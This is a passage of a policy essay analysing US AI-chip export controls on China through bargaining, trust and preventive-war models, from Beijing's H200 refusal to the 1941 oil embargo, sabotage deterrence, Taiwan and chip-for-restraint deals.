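The choice can be put as a simple comparison. Let B be what imported chips are worth to China while the supply lasts. Buying them takes customers, revenue and engineers' attention away from domestic chipmakers, which costs China an amount L if the United States later cuts off the supply. If q is the probability of a cut-off, refusing the chips pays when:

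q × L > B

Chinese chips can already do much of the work of inference, so the benefit of importing American chips (B) is small. Inference is also the market where domestic firms have most to lose, so the loss if imports are later cut off (L) is large. With illustrative values of B = 1 and L = 4, China does better to refuse the chips if a cut-off is more than 25% likely. In training, Chinese chips are a poor substitute and few domestic sales are at stake. With B = 2 and L = 1, China does better to accept the chips, however likely a cut-off is. A government reasoning this way would let in some H200s for training and keep the rest out, which is roughly what Beijing has reportedly done.

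Beijing has good reason to think that q is high. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China for about a year, and the H20 for little more than a year, before Washington stopped the sales. Nvidia itself halted the H200 eleven months after Trump allowed it. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) concludes that China expects the United States to cut it off at any time and will therefore keep subsidising its own industry whatever Washington lets it buy. He reports that Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools at home.

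The weakest part of this reasoning is L, the loss that imports cause Chinese chipmakers. While supply limits Huawei's sales, an imported H200 displaces almost none of them, so any loss has to come later or through software. Imports could discourage investors from building chip factories by lowering the demand they expect years ahead, and engineers who write programs for Nvidia chips are not improving the software for Huawei's. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them. Beijing may have overestimated L and deprived its laboratories of useful chips as a result.

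The refusal is weak evidence of whether Beijing sees a fixed American strategy or a divided government, because both beliefs imply a high probability of a cutoff (q). A determined opponent would cut off supplies on purpose, and a divided government could do so after the next scandal or election. The refusal does show that Beijing will not rely on American promises of supply for anything it can do with its own chips.

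### After the November 2026 rule

The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but a week later Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027. The suspension was due to expire on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls runs until 10 January, as do other parts of the trade truce. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft.

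Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". Xi had other reasons to stay calm, as he was due to meet Trump again in December at the G20 summit in Florida and the Communist Party will hold its leadership congress in 2027. Trump had also helped bring Jensen Huang back to Nvidia the day before the extension. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought this reassured Beijing that the president still believed in selling chips to China.

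The extension is for only two months, whereas the one in 2025 was for a year. It ends before 17 February, the date by which data centres already serving Chinese customers must have American licences. Beijing will therefore have to decide about the minerals again before the rule takes full effect, but by then it will know how strictly Washington intends to enforce the rule.

China's restraint was not complete. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that on 30 November China imposed export controls on some advanced robots and their parts, citing national security. The controls apply to every country, which let Beijing show what it could withhold without openly responding to the chip rule. The American government has also complained about six Chinese decrees issued since April that govern how companies operating in China behave at home and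 abroad. Beijing calls the decrees defensive, according to Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning, citing double standards*.

The two main Chinese readings of Washington predict much of this conduct equally well:

| Chinese conduct | If American strategy is fixed | If Beijing can manage a divided Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for self-reliance | Expected | Expected, as insurance |
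| Refusing the H20 and most H200s | Expected | Expected, if supply may stop again |
| Letting in some H200s for training | Expected, before the next cut-off | Expected |
| Banning mineral exports, then suspending the bans | Partly expected, as deterrence | Expected |
| Restraint after the November rule | Expected only to gain time | Expected |

Only the last two rows support one reading over the other, and they support the reading that Washington is divided. Chinese leaders seem to believe that American hostility to their technological rise will last, but that they can delay, soften or trade away particular measures. They would probably have let the mineral ban return in November if they held only the first belief, and would have taken the H200s if they held only the second.

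The idea that the pressure helps China fits this record least well, because a government that welcomed the controls would not keep asking Washington to remove them. The Chinese government may hold the narrower view that losing finished chips is bearable and even useful, but losing memory and chipmaking machines is not.

### Whether Chinese leaders expect a decisive advantage

China's official AI policy puts more weight on use than on reaching any particular level of capability. Some Americans, by contrast, expect that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain an advantage that its rivals cannot reverse. Chinese leaders do consider AI important: the government's 2017 plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2018 Xi called AI a strategic technology that would lead the next industrial transformation. But the "AI Plus" plan of August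 2025 sets targets for how widely the economy adopts AI, and a month before its release Xi asked whether every province really needed to build industries around AI, computing power and electric cars.

China's military purchases also look gradual. Bresnick describes a study in which his research centre at Georgetown University examined thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. Many of the requests are for fairly small sums and have short deadlines, and their uses range from drone swarms to software that helps officers make decisions. He thinks the armed forces expect the improvements to add up over time.

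Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips is the strongest evidence of how it sees the AI competition. If Xi expected AI to decide the competition within a few years, getting more chips now would matter far more to him than having a healthier domestic chip industry in the 2030s, and he would have let in every chip he could get. The refusal makes sense only if Beijing expects the competition to last long enough for domestic chipmakers to matter, or if it thought that rented and smuggled chips already gave its best laboratories enough computing power for training.

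The second possibility is a serious one, but the November rule has made renting much harder. If Beijing now lets the Hong Kong stock into the mainland for training, that will suggest Chinese leaders care more about the most advanced models than their earlier refusals implied.

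## Whether the controls make the commitment problem worse

In Fearon's model, nobody can rely on the rising state's promises. Chinese leaders who expect American hostility to last have the same trouble with American promises. When Washington offers to sell a chip, or says that its restrictions will go no further, Beijing has to guess whether the promise will outlast the president who made it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach risks setting off a conflict with China. The controls could do so by convincing Beijing that Washington means to contain it, making it expect a wider cut-off of trade, leaving it facing decline, or teaching it that American promises do not last.

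### What Beijing can infer about American aims

Political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) gives the best-known formal account of how one state comes to trust another. In its model, a trustworthy government prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, while an untrustworthy one has the opposite preference. Neither government knows which type the other is. Each cooperates only if it thinks the other is sufficiently likely to be trustworthy, and it needs more confidence the more it would lose by being wrong.

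Words do little to raise that confidence, because trustworthy and untrustworthy governments would say the same things. A gesture can raise it if the risk is too great for an untrustworthy government but acceptable to a trustworthy one. Kydd's main case is Mikhail Gorbachev. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men and asked for nothing in return. Western governments that had discounted his speeches found these steps harder to dismiss.

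Tightening export controls has the opposite effect. Suppose Beijing starts out thinking it equally likely that Washington has limited military aims or wants to contain China in general. Suppose also that a government with limited aims would tighten the controls in 30% of years, and a government bent on containment in 90%. After one year of tightening, Bayes' rule gives Beijing's new estimate that American aims are limited:

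(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

A second round lowers the estimate to 10%, and a third to under 4%. The percentages are invented, but the Biden administration did tighten the rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each round seems to matter less than the one before because there is less trust left to lose, and hardly any by the third.

The controls could have made the commitment problem worse only if Beijing had some trust in Washington to begin with. Xi was warning about dependence on foreign technology in 2016, and the US ban on ZTE came four years before the first large chip rule. If Chinese leaders had already concluded that Washington meant to contain China, the controls confirmed that belief and did little further damage to trust. But China kept buying American chips and machines in enormous quantities until 2022, and a government certain of containment would probably have stopped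 sooner.

Defenders of the controls reply that a narrow restriction can reassure China, because a government that wanted to cripple its economy would not set a performance threshold and allow the sale of everything below it. This argument has some merit. The upper threshold of 4,800 TPP has not moved since October 2023, and even the November 2026 rule leaves each data centre abroad free to rent some computing power to Chinese customers.

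But a threshold reassures buyers only if chips below it remain available. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 limits, but Washington stopped its sale in April 2025. The controls on memory and chipmaking machines are also hard to present as narrow, because they restrict China's ability to make its own chips for any purpose. Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" had no limit that Beijing could have planned around.

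Under the same invented percentages, a single year without tightening would raise Beijing's estimate that Washington is not bent on containment from under 4% to about 21%, because a government that was would rarely hold back. The chip sales of 2025 should therefore have reassured Beijing, but Lutnick undermined that by saying they were meant to get Chinese developers "addicted". If a government bent on containment would sell chips as readily as a friendly one, in order to keep Chinese firms dependent, Beijing can't infer from a sale which kind of government it faces.

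The political scientist Karl Mueller gives a more general reason for doubt in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and four others. He writes that foreign audiences will nearly always find some word or action that fits their existing suspicions, so restraint may not change their impression much. If so, trust is easier to destroy than to rebuild, which is a drawback of controls that began with no stated end.

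### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland, who teaches international politics at the University of Virginia, thinks that what states expect from trade matters more than how much they trade. In Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), an episode of the Odd Lots podcast, he argues that a dependent state will keep the peace as long as it expects trade to continue, and will turn aggressive when it expects to be cut off. He places this view between two older ones, that of liberals, who hold that trade brings peace because both sides profit from it, and that of many realists, who hold that it brings conflict because states fear depending on each other.

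The idea fits on one line. Let e be the chance that trade stays open, B the benefit if it does, and A the cost of being cut off after the economy has come to rely on it. Then:

Expected value of trade = e × B − (1 − e) × A

If being cut off would hurt a state three times as much as trade helps it, the expected value of trade turns negative once the probability that trade continues (e) falls below 75%. Greater dependence raises the harm from a cutoff (A), so the state with the most to gain from trade is also the first to become alarmed as that probability falls.

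Copeland's *A World Safe for Commerce* applies this to American history. A review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, lists three causes in his model: a great power's drive to widen its own economic sphere, its dependence on trade outside that sphere, and its expectations about that trade, which matter most. Copeland counts at least three-quarters of the big conflicts between great powers in the past 250 years as directly related to commerce. But nearly every great power has had some commercial quarrel with its enemies, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

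Copeland argues that Washington should accept some relative loss and let China grow through trade, so that China has a reason to keep the peace. He thinks controls on AI chips matter even though they affect a small part of total trade, because the type of product counts. He compares the chips to petrol, which is a tiny part of a car's weight but which nobody can drive without.

### The oil embargo of 1941

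His main cautionary example is Japan. In July 1939, two years into Japan's war against China, the United States gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan. A year later President Roosevelt restricted exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap metal. In September 1940, as Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, he banned all exports of iron and steel scrap. He still allowed exports of ordinary oil because he feared that cutting them off would drive Japan to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

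In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of those oilfields and of British Malaya. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, so Japan needed permission to pay for American goods. Britain and the Dutch followed. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Roosevelt seems to have intended to keep licensing some of these purchases, but the officials who ran the freeze, among them Dean Acheson at the State Department, released no money for them. By September the freeze had become a complete embargo. Historians still argue about how much of this Roosevelt knew.

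The chief of Japan's naval staff told the emperor that the country had oil for about two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. Each month of negotiation used up part of the reserve. In September the government decided to prepare for war while it kept negotiating. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, asked to meet Roosevelt, who wanted the two sides to agree on principles first. Konoe resigned in October, and General Hideki Tojo replaced him.

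On 20 November Japan offered to pull its troops out of southern Indochina in return for oil, among other terms. American officials drafted a three-month truce that would have allowed some oil through, then dropped it after China objected and Britain expressed doubts. On 26 November Secretary of State Cordell Hull proposed instead that Japan leave China and Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and invaded Malaya at almost the same moment, as a step toward seizing the oil in the Dutch East Indies.

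Copeland estimates that the cut-off was making Japan decline by about 20% a year. Japan's navy had about 70% of American tonnage in 1941, and Japan expected that to fall to about 30% by 1944 because Congress had voted for a vast shipbuilding programme. Japan could fight in 1941 or fight later on much worse terms.

The failure of the November truce also shows a commitment problem on both sides. If Japan withdrew and the oil resumed, Washington could stop it again once the troops had gone. If Washington sent the oil first, Japan could stockpile it and advance south anyway. The case fits well with McCormack and Pascoe's finding that very harsh sanctions can provoke the target to attack.

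Even so, the embargo was not the only cause. Japan had been conquering parts of China since 1931, and the United States imposed the freeze in response to a further advance. Copeland traces the invasion of Manchuria to the American tariff of 1930, which he says cost Japan two-thirds of its trade. That seems to overstate the tariff's effect. Raw silk, Japan's largest export to the United States, entered free of duty, so the collapse of American incomes and silk prices must have caused much of the loss.

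Chip controls put less time pressure on China than the oil embargo put on Japan. The embargo set a deadline because Japan was burning its oil, while the chips China already owns will run for years. A shortage of AI chips slows laboratories and raises the price of computing, but it does not stop ships, factories or tanks, and China still has perhaps a seventh of the world's AI compute. China can also make some chips, whereas Japan had almost no oil of its own.

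Japan could get oil back through war, by capturing oilfields and repairing them. If China captured TSMC's factories, it could probably make few advanced chips with them, because the machines need Dutch, Japanese and American parts, software and engineers. China can also retaliate without going to war, by restricting rare earth exports, and Japan had no comparable option. Japan also attacked the United States before it had nuclear weapons, which could now destroy Chinese cities within an hour.

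Copeland does not expect a repeat. He thinks Chinese leaders know this history, and that an attack on Taiwan is very unlikely because sanctions and broken supply chains would cause the decline they want to avoid. He prefers the parallel with Britain's treatment of its American colonies between 1750 and 1776, when a declining power restricted a rising one's trade until it rebelled. That case fits the chip controls better in one respect, because Britain meant its restrictions to keep the colonies from moving into more profitable industries. But it was a revolt inside an empire, so we can learn little from it about two states with nuclear weapons.

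The theory is more useful for identifying what would be dangerous than for explaining what has happened. A ban on the best AI chips worries Beijing mainly because it may signal wider cut-offs. If Washington also cut off ordinary chips, aircraft parts and finance, the situation would be much more like 1941.

### China as the declining state

The preventive reading makes the United States the state that fears decline. But if American laboratories pull away while the controls hold Chinese ones back, the forecast may flip. Let p again be the American chance of winning a war, so that China's is 1 − p, and keep δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1. China should fight if:

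(1 − p(now)) − c > (1 − δ) + δ × (1 − p(next) + c)

Suppose the two are evenly matched, at p = 0.5, and China expects p to rise to 0.9. War now is worth 0.40 a period to China. The best deal the United States can credibly offer is the whole prize now and a fifth of it afterwards, which is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so China should fight. The same is true if China expects p to rise to anything above about 0.77.

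If China is already well behind, at p = 0.7, war is worth only 0.20 to it, and the best deal beats that unless p rises above about 0.99. A state that is already likely to lose a war has little reason to start one unless its rival is about to become almost certain to win.

As before, much depends on who sets the terms later. The table gives the range within which p can move in a single step without ruling out a bargain. The United States has reason to fight below that range, and China has reason to fight above it.

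| American chance of winning now | Range if the declining state gets the best possible deal | Range if the rising state sets later terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 to 0.99 | 0.66 to 0.79 |

The right-hand column shows that if a stronger United States would leave China no more than it needed to prevent a war, a rise in p from 0.7 to 0.8 would be enough to give China a preventive motive. Controls meant to stop p from falling could then do harm by raising it.

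Fearon himself doubts that AI will move p very far between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most tasks, will not let a state escape nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can test in advance. A threatened state could also add decoys, move its submarines into inland lakes, or hide weapons near the attacker's cities.

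He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more may win even if its army is weaker. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a far bigger economy, yet it cannot safely invade. So getting to AGI first would give neither Washington nor Beijing an advantage that justifies a preventive attack.

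The model supports him, since a nuclear war would cost China too much for any American gain to make fighting the better choice.

Leaders may still disagree with Fearon, and Mueller insists that their beliefs are what matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal procedure. The exercises aren't direct evidence about Beijing, since the participants were advising Washington, but Chinese officials with the same belief might well reason the same way.

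To justify restrictions that cost American firms billions, American officials have to say that AI is decisive, but saying so may make the commitment problem worse. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asks in the newsletter *Import AI 430* whether it is wise to tell policymakers how much powerful AI could change if that belief makes an attack more likely. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. American officials have done the opposite, and the press release for the November 2026 rule referred to American leadership in "super intelligence".

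For now, Chinese leaders do not seem to hold this belief, and their plans emphasise adopting AI across the economy. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, predicts that China will follow American progress closely and competently, but notes that influential people there are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly, most likely because of an unexpected American breakthrough.

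*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines the question more systematically. It lists the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applies them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which weakens the argument that a trailing China would strike first. A state that already had AGI might expect an attack to do it less harm and know better what it would lose without its monopoly, while a trailing state would be attacking a stronger rival based on a guess about AGI's value. But the finding gives Beijing its own reason to worry, since the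 United States is the state most likely to hold a monopoly.

### Sabotage as a substitute for war

China could also turn to sabotage instead of going to war or accepting the shift in power. Suppose that in the even match above, sabotage slowed American progress so that p reached 0.7 instead of 0.9. China's best deal would then be worth 0.46 instead of 0.28. Sabotage would be better for China than war if the losses from it were less than 0.06 a period, and better than doing nothing if they were less than 0.18. Denial appeals to the United States for the same reason.

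*Superintelligence Strategy*, whose proposals for guarding chips resemble nuclear export rules, builds a theory of deterrence on this. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Their methods could escalate from spying to having insiders covertly corrupt training data, then to cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to missile strikes.

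They think this standoff already exists, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, put data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They also note that in the early 1960s the US government seriously studied ways to cripple China's nuclear programme.

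The theory is hard to reconcile with a strict chip embargo on China. It holds that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and the controls are meant to produce one. Mueller adds that a state losing the race may gladly sacrifice a weaker asset to destroy its opponent's stronger one. If the controls leave China with fewer and weaker data centres, it loses less when the United States retaliates in kind, so the threat of retaliation deters it less.

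There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would keep the peace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers the threat neither credible nor stabilising and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and greater resilience instead. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large, duplicated and privately owned, so it would be difficult to leave open to attack even deliberately. Small covert attacks are hard to trace and therefore hard to deter, but they also do less damage. A victim might respond outside the AI sector.

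Mueller also suggests that China may not want to stop the United States. It could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learn, and then apply it better. A preventive attack would ruin that plan. But China would need enough chips to run what it copied. Controls tight enough to prevent this would remove one of Beijing's better reasons not to attack. This is an argument for leaving China some compute, regardless of Nvidia's sales.

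### Taiwan

People have long said that Taiwan has a "silicon shield", meaning that China would not attack an island whose chips it needed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that the controls have weakened it. If the best chips go to American companies and not to Chinese ones, destroying or cutting off TSMC's factories would hurt the United States more. They add that China's opportunity will not last, because TSMC has pledged more than $100 billion for plants and research in Arizona, although they doubt the United States can meaningfully reduce its dependence on Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

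They do not predict an invasion. They write that politics comes first in Beijing's thinking about Taiwan and that Xi has reasons for caution, including a weak economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces and possible doubts that AGI is near. But they worry about what happens if Chinese leaders decide that they are falling irrevocably behind. They wrote in August 2025, before Washington approved sales to China of the H200, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. By their logic, those sales should restore the shield a little, and the November 2026 restrictions on renting should weaken it again.

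A war over Taiwan would be a poor way to level the AI competition. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* tentatively suggests that the United States might keep much of its compute advantage even if Taiwanese production stopped, because China depends on Taiwan too. Earlier estimates support this, with ChinaTalk attributing about two-thirds of China's compute to foreign chips that were bought, smuggled or rented.

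If all supply from Taiwan ended, the United States would still hold roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, while China would have about 1.8 million inside its borders. At its 2026 output of 880,000 a year, Huawei would need about fourteen years to close the gap. But by ending the supply, China would stop the gap from growing, and a declining state cares most about the growth. How long the effect lasted would depend on how fast others could replace TSMC. The post cites one estimate that rival firms would need 20 months to catch up, and another that world production could fall to early-2000s levels for about fifteen years.

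Denying China chips may also make an attack less likely. Fearon's example of a useful military application of AGI is better targeting, which could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. If the controls delay that capability, they leave China less confident of winning. They would weaken deterrence if they spread so far that China had little trade left to lose, the danger that Mayer and colleagues found in Ukraine's case. China still buys large quantities of less advanced chips from Taiwan, so most of the deterrent effect of trade remains.

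Neither effect has been measured. Both are probably small compared with the political reasons for and against an invasion. Together they could raise or lower the risk of invasion, depending on whether Chinese leaders come to believe that AI will soon decide the rivalry. The claim that denying China chips is driving it towards war over Taiwan therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

### Promises that do not last

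American policy on chips has changed so often that even a sincere promise is worth little. For example, Washington reversed its policy on the H20 twice in about three months.

The cost of such a record can be calculated. Suppose Washington grants China something of steady value, and each year there is a chance r that it withdraws the grant for good. Compared with a permanent grant, it is worth:

(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δ × (1 − r))

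With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of withdrawal each year, the grant is worth 53% of a permanent one. With a 50% chance each year, it is worth 18%, so Washington would have to offer more than five times as much to get the same concession in return. This holds even if Beijing believes that the current president means what he says.

An older case comes from the Cold War. According to the Independent Institute, Copeland argues that the Nixon administration's 1972 trade deal led Moscow to hold back somewhat in Vietnam and the Middle East. After domestic politics kept Washington from delivering the trade, the Soviet Union renewed its support for North Vietnam, moved into several African countries and invaded Afghanistan. Moscow had other reasons for each of these moves, and the invasion came seven years after the deal, so the case shows at most that broken trade promises removed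 one source of restraint.

Reversals also have an advantage. They give Beijing a reason to negotiate, because a government that has dropped a restriction once may do so again. If the Trump administration had kept every control in place, Chinese leaders would have had more reason to think that nothing they offered could matter. Beijing can reasonably conclude both that Washington will trade and that China should collect its side of any deal immediately.

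Chips suit such a trade fairly well because they are durable. Once an H200 is in a Shanghai data centre, a new rule in Washington cannot remove it. A deal that delivers chips quickly therefore needs much less trust than one that promises access for years. Fitting chips with remote controls, as some have proposed, would change this. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists remote deactivation among the possible penalties for breaking future AI safety standards. Remote deactivation would help enforce an agreement, but it would also make every chip China buys depend on continued American goodwill.

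### How the controls could ease the problem

Defenders of the controls can reply that, in the same theory, a slower shift in power leaves more room for a bargain. By the rough calculation earlier, three years of controls add about nine months to China's lag. That might be enough if the two governments can settle terms within a few months, but it would hardly matter if they need years.

The controls also help only if they hold the balance of power steady. The table above shows a range of p in which neither state has a preventive motive. The controls keep p in that range if they hold it near 0.7 when it would otherwise have dropped. If they widen the American lead as far as possible, they replace an American preventive motive with a Chinese one. The older sliding scale, under which the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead and sold China older chips, would probably ease the commitment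 problem more than the policy that replaced it. This advantage holds only if Washington can judge the balance, and nobody can measure p.

The controls also make racing more expensive for China. If catching up costs more than it is worth, Beijing might prefer an agreed limit. So far it has chosen to keep racing, spending on chip funds and electricity subsidies and turning away imported H200s. Much of that money goes into factories that will still be there in the 2030s, so continuing the race becomes cheaper for China over time. Because of smuggling and renting, Washington can now estimate Chinese compute only very roughly. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that uncertainty about a rival's progress is the main source of instability before AGI arrives. If so, controls that make Chinese compute harder to estimate add to the danger.

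Finally, the controls give Washington something to trade for Chinese concessions. But they are useful in bargaining only if Washington is prepared to lift them, and if it is, they cannot reliably prevent a power shift.

### The truce as a test

The Biden administration would not bargain over the controls, and the US became willing to do so only after China began requiring licences for rare-earth exports in April 2025. Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% that month, and on 12 May the US cut its tariffs to about 30% and China cut its own to about 10%. Copeland took this as evidence that officials in Washington could learn from the 1930s, and predicted a broader agreement. The two countries reached one at Busan that October, after a second and harsher exchange of restrictions.

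The record supports the critics' argument about trust much more than their argument about war. Beijing made a large sacrifice by turning down chips that its own companies wanted, partly because it expects the supply to stop. But unlike Japan, which went to war in 1941, China has responded to each American cut-off with a limited cut-off of its own, and suspended it when Washington made concessions. There is no well-documented case of China sabotaging an American AI project, although successful covert sabotage might not become public.

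The truce also supports part of the defenders' case, because Washington did trade away restrictions for minerals that its factories needed. But the controls alone had produced no bargain in more than two years, and Washington became interested in one only because of Chinese leverage. The truce also included no limit on AI and no promise about how either state would use its strength later.

The truce works because it requires little trust. Each government suspends, for periods as short as two months, a measure that it can restore within days, and each can see at once whether the other has done the same. According to Mueller, rewards work best when they are continuing, depend on good behaviour and leave little reason to cheat, and the truce comes close to this. The truce may also work because, in the model, a bargain can survive a larger shift in power when a break would do more damage. By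 restricting minerals, China made an economic break more damaging for the United States, and so made a bargain easier to reach.

One truce is a small sample, and some researchers would add to it with simulations in which language models play governments and respond to each other's moves. It would be easy to simulate Washington and Beijing with and without the controls and count how often they fight, but the results would be weak evidence. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies using simulated agents, 15 of which judged their results on plausibility alone. It also reports that agents playing roles tend to agree with each other too readily and misrepresent the groups they stand for. It proposes scoring simulated policies against what happened afterwards, with the October 2022 chip rule as a running example. That is an improvement, but nobody can score a simulation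 of a Chinese preventive attack this way, because there has been none. With any past policy, a model may also have learned the outcome in training.

Beijing and Washington are both spending heavily to end the dependence on each other that made the truce possible. China wants to make its own chips, and the United States wants mines and refineries outside China. If China gets its chips first, Beijing could threaten to cut off minerals, and Washington could no longer respond by threatening to withhold chips. If the United States gets its minerals first, it could tighten the controls again without fearing a shortage at its factories. Either way, the state that is still dependent will have reason to doubt that the other will keep renewing the truce.

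## How the controls affect later agreements to restrain AI

Unlike the trade truce, a restraint agreement would oblige both governments to limit their AI. It might cap the size of training runs, require companies to test models before release, or reserve some military decisions for humans.

The controls could make an agreement to restrain AI easier to reach. They could give the United States enough of a lead to slow down, and something to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint. They could also keep the chip supply concentrated enough for inspectors to count the chips, and put pressure on Beijing to negotiate. But the controls could also make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing could insist that Washington lift them first, treat safety proposals as another way to deny China technology, or reject location-reporting chips as a form of surveillance. China could also come to rely on domestic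 chips that no foreign government can count.

### Whether a lead makes a slowdown affordable

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the controls in two 2025 essays, for different reasons. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January, he wrote that building AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips. If the controls kept China from getting them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might turn that into a lasting advantage. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April, he was more concerned that researchers could not yet explain why models behave as they do. He thought democracies with a lead of a year or two could use part of it to solve that problem and still stay ahead.

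By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling outright for slower progress. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic adopted the first proposal on its own, but the other two need its rivals' agreement.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out the link between a lead and caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Caution slows a team down. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its level of caution. With two teams that can see each other's progress, the leader can afford a caution level of:

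s = L ÷ f (but never more than 1)

L is the leader's head start, as a fraction of the time that skipping every precaution would save, and f is how much the trailing team fears its rival's success, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the trailing team lets the leader win, its expected value is s × (1 − f), where s is the leader's level of caution. If it cuts its own caution to just below s − L, it overtakes the leader and its expected value is almost s − L. Overtaking is the better choice once s is larger than L ÷ f, so a leader more careful than that will lose to a more reckless rival.

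Suppose that skipping every precaution would save a year, the leader is four months ahead, and f is 0.5. The leader can then exercise two-thirds of full caution. With a six-month lead, it can exercise full caution. But if the measures that lengthened the lead also convince the trailing state that the leader will use AI against it, and f rises to 0.75, the leader is back to two-thirds. These numbers are invented, but the model shows how worse relations can cancel out the benefit of a longer lead.

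The lead from the controls is probably shorter than Amodei hoped. The rough calculation earlier gave about nine months after three years of controls, and ChinaTalk estimated that the November 2026 rule is worth six months if Washington enforces it. A pause might shorten the lead by less than the length of the pause, though, because Chinese laboratories learn from American ones and would probably slow down too if the Americans stopped. The bigger obstacle is that an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. A lead over China doesn't help a laboratory that is two months ahead of a competitor in the same city, so using the lead to pause would take a law or an agreement among American firms.

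The Trump administration has mostly treated the US lead in AI as something to protect. In September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit he said that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) also quotes him as saying "whoever wins SI wins", where SI means super intelligence. Believing the United States was ahead may have made him more willing to accept some rules. But he already believed this in September, when he was still reluctant, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points to another source of pressure, a growing number of technology outages that had led him to replace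 the White House's cyber director.

### Paying for restraint with chips

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed using access to chips as a reward. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. O'Keefe wrote mainly about the United States and its allies, but Washington could similarly offer China chips in return for a limit on AI.

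Chips are awkward to trade in an agreement because the seller can stop deliveries but can't take back the chips it has delivered. Suppose the United States agrees to send China 100,000 H200s at the start of every quarter, as long as China keeps its training runs below an agreed size. Each chip lasts four years. After two years China secretly breaks the limit, and the United States takes two more quarters to find out. It then stops the deliveries, but China keeps the 1 million chips it has already received, all of which are still within their four-year life.

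By that point China has received ten deliveries, or a million chips. The share of their working life still to come is:

1 − (n + 1) ÷ (2 × life) = 1 − 11 ÷ 32 ≈ 66%

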